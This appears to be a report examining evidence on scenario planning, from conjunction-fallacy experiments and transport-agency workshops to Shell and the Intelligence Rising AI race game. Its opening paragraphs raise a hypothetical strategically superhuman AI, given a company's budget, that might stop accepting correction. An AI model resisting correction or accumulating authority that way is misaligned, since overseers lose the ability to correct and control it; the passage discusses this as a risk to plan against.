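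Alignment is the clearest case of a problem that can't wait. The essay that introduced the idea of strategically superhuman agents calls for compatible goals or enforceable limits to be in place before anyone builds one. Limits would require people to judge an AI's abilities more accurately as it approaches human level. Weaker AI might help with the research, but it wouldn't be safe to leave the problem to a strategically superhuman agent.

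One reader proposed a third possibility, based on Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An AI that knows it is uncertain about what people want has a reason to ask permission and defer to them. This is probably best understood as a way to give an AI compatible goals, because the uncertainty helps only if the AI already wants to do what people want.

Companies' decisions about delegation also matter. If a board promotes a sufficiently skilled AI from Tier 1 to Tier 4, it gives the AI the money and authority it needs to count as strategically superhuman. The board might do this mainly because its competitors have.

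The ladder's four conditions mostly protect the company. The one that comes closest to addressing this wider danger is whether the company can reverse its AI's mistakes. With a strategically superhuman AI, that would depend on whether the AI still accepted correction once it controlled the budget, so a board would need good evidence that it would before handing the budget over.

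## Does scenario planning improve judgment and decisions?

People credit scenario planning with widening their thinking, improving their decisions and predicting what will happen. Some experiments support the claim that it widens thinking. A few laboratory results on decisions are encouraging, but there is very little evidence from real organisations. The evidence for prediction is weakest, and many practitioners don't claim that scenario planning predicts the future.

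### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, although two events together can't be likelier than either one alone. Adding a dramatic rise in oil prices to another scenario similarly raised the estimate for a 30% fall in American oil consumption from 0.22% to 0.36%.

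The extra detail gave people a cause, which made the effect easier to imagine. Planners add causes because a scenario without them is useless for testing a plan, but those causes also make the scenario seem more likely than it is.

Suppose a story about AI replacing strategists has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole story is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Each step is likely, so a reader who agrees with each one may believe the whole story is likely too. For the story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

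A scenario's ending can be much more likely than the particular path it describes. If six independent paths led to the same ending, each with an 11% chance, there would be about a 50% chance that at least one of them happened. A missed prediction in *AI 2027* is therefore stronger evidence against its path than against its ending.

Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% made this error. Planners could try asking in how many of 100 possible futures a scenario happens, though 100 futures are harder to picture than 100 men.

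Writing several scenarios can also inflate the probabilities people give them. In *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had specialists imagine various futures for Canada or Japan. The more possibilities they imagined in detail, the more probability they assigned, until the total exceeded 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this. Suppose a committee gave the four strategic management scenarios probabilities of 40%, 50%, 35% and 15%, which add up to 140%. Dividing each by 1.4 would fix the total, but the committee should also ask which scenario it had come to think too likely by imagining it in detail.

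Seeing one scenario can also distort people's forecasts under the opposite one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* describes two experiments in which people forecast product demand and a stock market index, assuming either the best or the worst case. Their forecasts were more extreme when they had also seen the opposite scenario. The scenarios are alternatives, so seeing one shouldn't change what people expect in the other. A dean who reads about AI with superhuman strategic ability and then about a plateau might imagine that nothing changes in the plateau, and forget that AI would still get much cheaper.

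People may also dismiss a scenario they dislike. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked participants to imagine pessimistic scenarios for completing a task. Doing so didn't change participants' predictions of when they would finish or make those predictions more accurate, and participants consistently rated the pessimistic scenarios as less plausible than optimistic ones. Strategy professors who imagine AI making their subject obsolete might also underrate the plausibility of that scenario.

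### Do scenarios widen people's thinking?

In 1993 the strategy scholar Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios make people less sure of themselves. MBA students gave a best guess for quantities such as a company's market share, along with a range that they were 90% sure contained the true value. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. Schoemaker thought one bias was counteracting another, because people usually set their ranges too narrowly and vivid stories make extreme outcomes seem more likely.

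Three years later Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates forecast such things as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate decades ahead, and those who read one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, suggest that the results may conflict because only the later study had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics. People can also become surer of their best guess while admitting that the truth could be far from it.

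A more recent experiment suggests that the wording of the instructions matters. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues showed diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19 to 264 people with degrees. They randomly assigned each person to give "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low values for both prices and deaths, several months to a year ahead.

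| Instruction | Average high house price | Average low house price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £307,000 | £232,000 | £76,000 |
| Plausible | £313,000 | £222,000 | £91,000 |
| Surprising | £385,000 | £191,000 | £193,000 |

These figures are averages across a simple and a complex version of the diagram. The starting price was £264,244. Asking for "surprising" values doubled the gap, while asking for "plausible" values widened it only slightly compared with asking for "probable" ones.

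The result for COVID-19 is less convincing. With the simple diagram, the "surprising" group's gap was far larger than the "plausible" group's, but the answers varied so much that a few huge numbers probably account for most of the difference. With the complex diagram, the "surprising" group's gap was no larger. The participants were also online volunteers who spent about 20 minutes on one stage of a scenario exercise, whereas a company normally has experts do all of it.

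Still, the house price result is a problem for a common defence of the method. Many planners tell people to consider what is plausible, not just what seems probable. If people treat the two words as near-synonyms, this instruction won't broaden their thinking much. A group writing a plateau scenario for AI would do better to ask what would surprise it about a plateau. One answer might be that strategy consultants lose their jobs anyway because ordinary AI becomes almost free.

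Wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. Derbyshire and colleagues measured how far apart people's values were, which doesn't show whether their judgment had improved.

### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios in three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments for the next 30 years, such as highways, railway lines and ports. The experts who took part included government planners and chief executives of freight companies.

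Before each of the first two workshops, each expert recommended for or against the proposed investments and rated their confidence. Before the third, each expert chose how to invest. The experts then worked in groups, each on one of three or four scenarios, dividing 100 points among the investments and vetoing those that would be wasteful in that future. After lunch, the groups compared results, and the experts answered the original questions again.

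| Workshop and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Port: average confidence | 0.811 | 0.814 |
| State agency: recommendations against an investment | 20% | 27% |
| Federal agency: chose the least flexible option | 65% | 50% |
| Federal agency: chose a fairly flexible option | 12% | 23% |

Average confidence hardly changed, but many individual judgments did. Experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of cases at the state agency and 69% at the port. At the federal agency, they shifted from committing to specific projects towards more flexible ways of investing.

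Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this the scenarios caused. Some people would change their answers after any day of discussion, or just because they were asked twice. The 351 pairs of answers about flexibility came from only 27 experts, but the published significance tests treat them as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The questionnaire pointed out which options were more flexible, and experts who had just spent a day on uncertainty could easily have guessed which answer the organisers would like.

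The workshops also had the least effect on the judgments people were surest of. After working through a single scenario, experts at the port changed 71% of their judgments overall but only 37% of those they had called certain. Some of those certain judgments may have been right, but if scenario planning is meant to cure overconfidence, it most needs to work on judgments like these.

Flexibility isn't always better either, since some projects need a firm commitment. Nobody will know for decades whether the agencies' new preferences were wise. Laboratory studies can avoid this problem by using a simulation with a known best strategy. In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) had people play a business game in which they had to abandon a successful strategy to keep winning. Players who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new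 strategy and therefore to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had been very successful with the old strategy.

This is some of the best evidence that scenarios can improve a decision, but the game rewarded players for switching strategy. A scenario exercise that simply made everyone 20 percentage points more likely to switch would produce 20 more right decisions per hundred in a market that had changed, but 20 fewer in one that hadn't. A fair test for a field facing two AI futures would include a game in which the old strategy stays best, because a business school might do better to keep much of what it already teaches if AI capability plateaus.

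*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) supports the same conclusion with an experiment on 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced their framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when only the wording of the options changes. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just spent hours on a careful exercise will probably feel that they decided well.

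Scenarios have also made decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, some participants saw a product's past sales along with best-case and worst-case scenarios for it. They forecast demand less accurately than people who saw only the sales figures, and so chose worse production levels. They seem to have focused on whichever scenario fitted the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Someone reading about two AI futures could make the same mistake by favouring whichever one fits the latest news, such as a famous proof or a disappointing model.

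### Companies that use scenarios

Much of the evidence from companies consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a credit union whose only corporate sponsor was Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The credit union survived because its managers had considered futures in which they couldn't rely on Enron for growth and had reduced their dependence on it.

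The managers deserve credit, but stories like this would exist even if scenario planning did nothing. If 1,000 companies ran useless exercises and 2% happened to prepare for a shock that then hit them, there would be 20 success stories to publish. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such accounts extremely weak scientific evidence and recommends studying failures carefully. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful exercise in one organisation with a failed one in another. Two cases can suggest why an exercise might fail, but they are too few to show how often exercises fail.

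It is hard to tell cause from effect in the larger studies. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis found in 2001 that companies using scenario planning grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues note that stronger companies may be more likely to use it. Companies in trouble rarely pay their managers to spend months thinking about the distant future.

Rohrbeck and Kum's 2018 study had a better design. They measured how well companies' foresight practices matched their needs in 2008, then looked at how the companies were performing in 2015. The best-prepared companies were 33% more profitable than average. Because they measured foresight first, high profits in 2015 can't have paid for it. But companies with good managers in 2008 might have had both better foresight and better results later, even if the foresight contributed nothing. "Foresight" also covers much more than scenarios,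 including monitoring new technology and acting on what the company learns.

Shell is the most famous case. Phadnis and colleagues, like many others, say that businesses noticed scenario planning because of Shell's success in responding to the 1973 oil shock. The planners' 1972 warning of a supply disruption was an achievement, and it is good evidence that scenarios can widen a company's thinking.

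It is harder to show that Shell made better decisions as a result. The shock came less than two years after the warning, too soon for an oil company to redesign its refineries. If the scenarios helped, it was probably mostly after the shock, by letting managers recognise sooner that high prices would last. Measuring that effect would require comparing Shell with a similar oil company that had not used scenarios, but no two oil companies had the same fields, refineries and contracts.

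Accounts of scenario planning at Shell also depend heavily on the people who did it, including Wack, whose articles made it famous. McKiernan (2016), in *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience*, notes that the method had "varying success levels" inside the company before senior planners promoted its benefits outside it. A business school that adopts scenario planning because of Shell is relying on mostly one-sided accounts of one company's experience with one shock.

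### Is accuracy the wrong test?

Defenders of scenario planning reply that it shouldn't be judged by whether its scenarios come true. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2025) says that a useful scenario is plausible rather than probable, and that people can't judge what is probable under deep uncertainty. Most scenarios in a set must turn out wrong, since they contradict one another. A scenario can also be useful if people read it and prevent what it describes.

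This reply is fair to any single scenario, but a set of scenarios should still contain something close to what happens. Otherwise, people who prepared for every scenario in the set would still be surprised. The OECD's four AI scenarios did badly on this test, because by late 2026 AI's progress on software tasks had been faster than in any of them. Rejecting accuracy as a test also makes the evidence on decisions more important. If supporters can't show that scenario planning improves decisions either, they can claim only that it widens people's thinking, which is a much smaller benefit.

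A scenario's close match with past data may prove little, as *The Limits to Growth* shows. This 1972 book used a computer model to project population, industry, food, resources and pollution under different assumptions, and several of its scenarios ended in collapse. In 2021 the researcher Gaya Herrington compared four of the book's scenarios with decades of data. The two closest matches both showed growth stopping within about a decade, but only one led to a collapse. The scenario that had matched best in earlier comparisons was no longer among the closest two. The four scenarios hadn't yet diverged much, so half a century of data still couldn't show which one the world was following.

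Role-playing exercises have done better at prediction, at least for one kind of event. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts whose outcomes were already known. Experts and novices alike predicted the decisions very poorly when told to imagine themselves in the other person's position. When people took the roles of the opposing sides and interacted, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. Role-play might therefore help a company predict how a rival would respond to a takeover bid. The research is weaker support for a game about 2035, because nobody knows which organisations will matter then or what their options will be.

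Another approach is to combine scenarios with forecasts that people can score. In a 2020 essay in Foreign Affairs, Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed writing scenarios first, then asking forecasters clusters of short-term questions whose answers would show which scenario the world was moving towards. The scenarios would make the questions relevant, and the forecasts would help keep people from judging a scenario more likely just because it was vivid.

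Scoring can also show whether scenarios widen people's ranges by a useful amount. A standard score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the true value, and lower scores are better. Suppose a professor predicts how long a software task AI will be able to complete in late 2027, and her range is 60 to 200 hours before a scenario exercise and 40 to 500 hours afterwards.

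| True value | Score for 60 to 200 hours | Score for 40 to 500 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 140 | 460 |
| 300 hours | 140 + 20 × 100 = 2,140 | 460 |

If these were the only two possible values, the wider range would be better whenever 300 hours had more than a 16% chance. A department could randomly assign half of its staff to a scenario exercise, have everyone forecast 50 such quantities, and compare the scores a year later. This would be a cheap way to test whether scenarios improve judgment, although good forecasts wouldn't guarantee good decisions about what to teach.

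### Forty-three games about AI

The most extensive published record of an AI scenario exercise comes from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build very advanced AI. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. On each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, and a facilitator decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three facilitators learned from 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

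Theft of AI models or the secrets behind them was among the most common events. In about a third of the more recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's chip factories. Governments usually cooperated in the games that went well, and pausing development before AI reached the most advanced level often prevented a catastrophe. But no team that had AI at that level delayed deploying it because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

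No team delayed in any of the 43 games. If the games were independent and every one had offered the choice, this would be good evidence that teams like these delay less than 7% of the time. But the players knew the game was about to end, and they were risking nothing, while a real chief executive could go to prison or lose the company.

The designers also built some of the lessons into the game. Its rules let companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, so it's unsurprising that governments often fell behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made AI progress in the game faster than they expected, to show players that real progress might outpace their expectations. Real progress was closer to the game's pace than to the designers' estimates. The scenario was useful without being anyone's best forecast, but this was partly luck, because a game that made progress slower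 than its designers expected would have looked clearly wrong by 2024.

The paper doesn't measure the game's effects on its players. The facilitators had the impression that players could change their beliefs a great deal, became humbler about strategy and took cybersecurity more seriously. They say these are only impressions, and that a separate study using surveys and interviews would assess the effects more rigorously. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players already worked on AI or were training to, so they may have already believed what the game taught.

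A large change in players' beliefs could still be for the worse. An official who has watched rivals cheat on agreements in a game may conclude that agreements are pointless and advise the government to race. A good evaluation would therefore track what players did in their jobs over the following year and compare it with what was done by applicants who lost a random draw for places.

### Letting AI help write the scenarios

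Ramírez and colleagues describe how two companies used AI to build scenarios faster. Both began with what the article calls a "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future hidden in a company's strategy. Fazer, a Finnish food company, listed 15 of these assumptions and chose a few to challenge. Its managers had thought of climate change mainly as a reason to cut emissions. One of the new scenarios led them to consider what would happen if the crops they depended on failed.

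Unum's British subsidiary, which sells employee benefits, studied how AI might affect employment, a question closer to the two AI futures. Its executives expected only moderate disruption. In early 2025 the strategy team used language models to find sources, which staff then checked. Workshop participants mapped how AI might displace workers or create skilled jobs by 2040, and how far the government might intervene. AI then turned the results into narratives and three-minute videos for the executives.

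Ramírez and colleagues estimate that AI halved the time needed to produce the narratives and videos at Fazer and cut it by 40% at Unum. These figures are estimates rather than measurements, and they cover only one stage of the work. Both companies judged the results good enough to show senior managers, but nobody tested whether the managers made better decisions than they would have with scenarios made without AI, or with no scenarios.

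If a planning team saves time by letting AI fill in the gaps in a story, it may also lose the benefit that Kahn saw in writing out the details. It may never notice, for example, that it can't explain why boards would let a machine choose their mergers. Detail can make an unlikely future seem more likely, and videos make this problem worse by showing its people and streets. Unum found that videos helped executives grasp each scenario quickly. Before showing one, a team could write down how likely it thinks the scenario is, and ask the executives to do the same before and after watching. If the executives' estimates rise, the video has persuaded them without giving them any new evidence.
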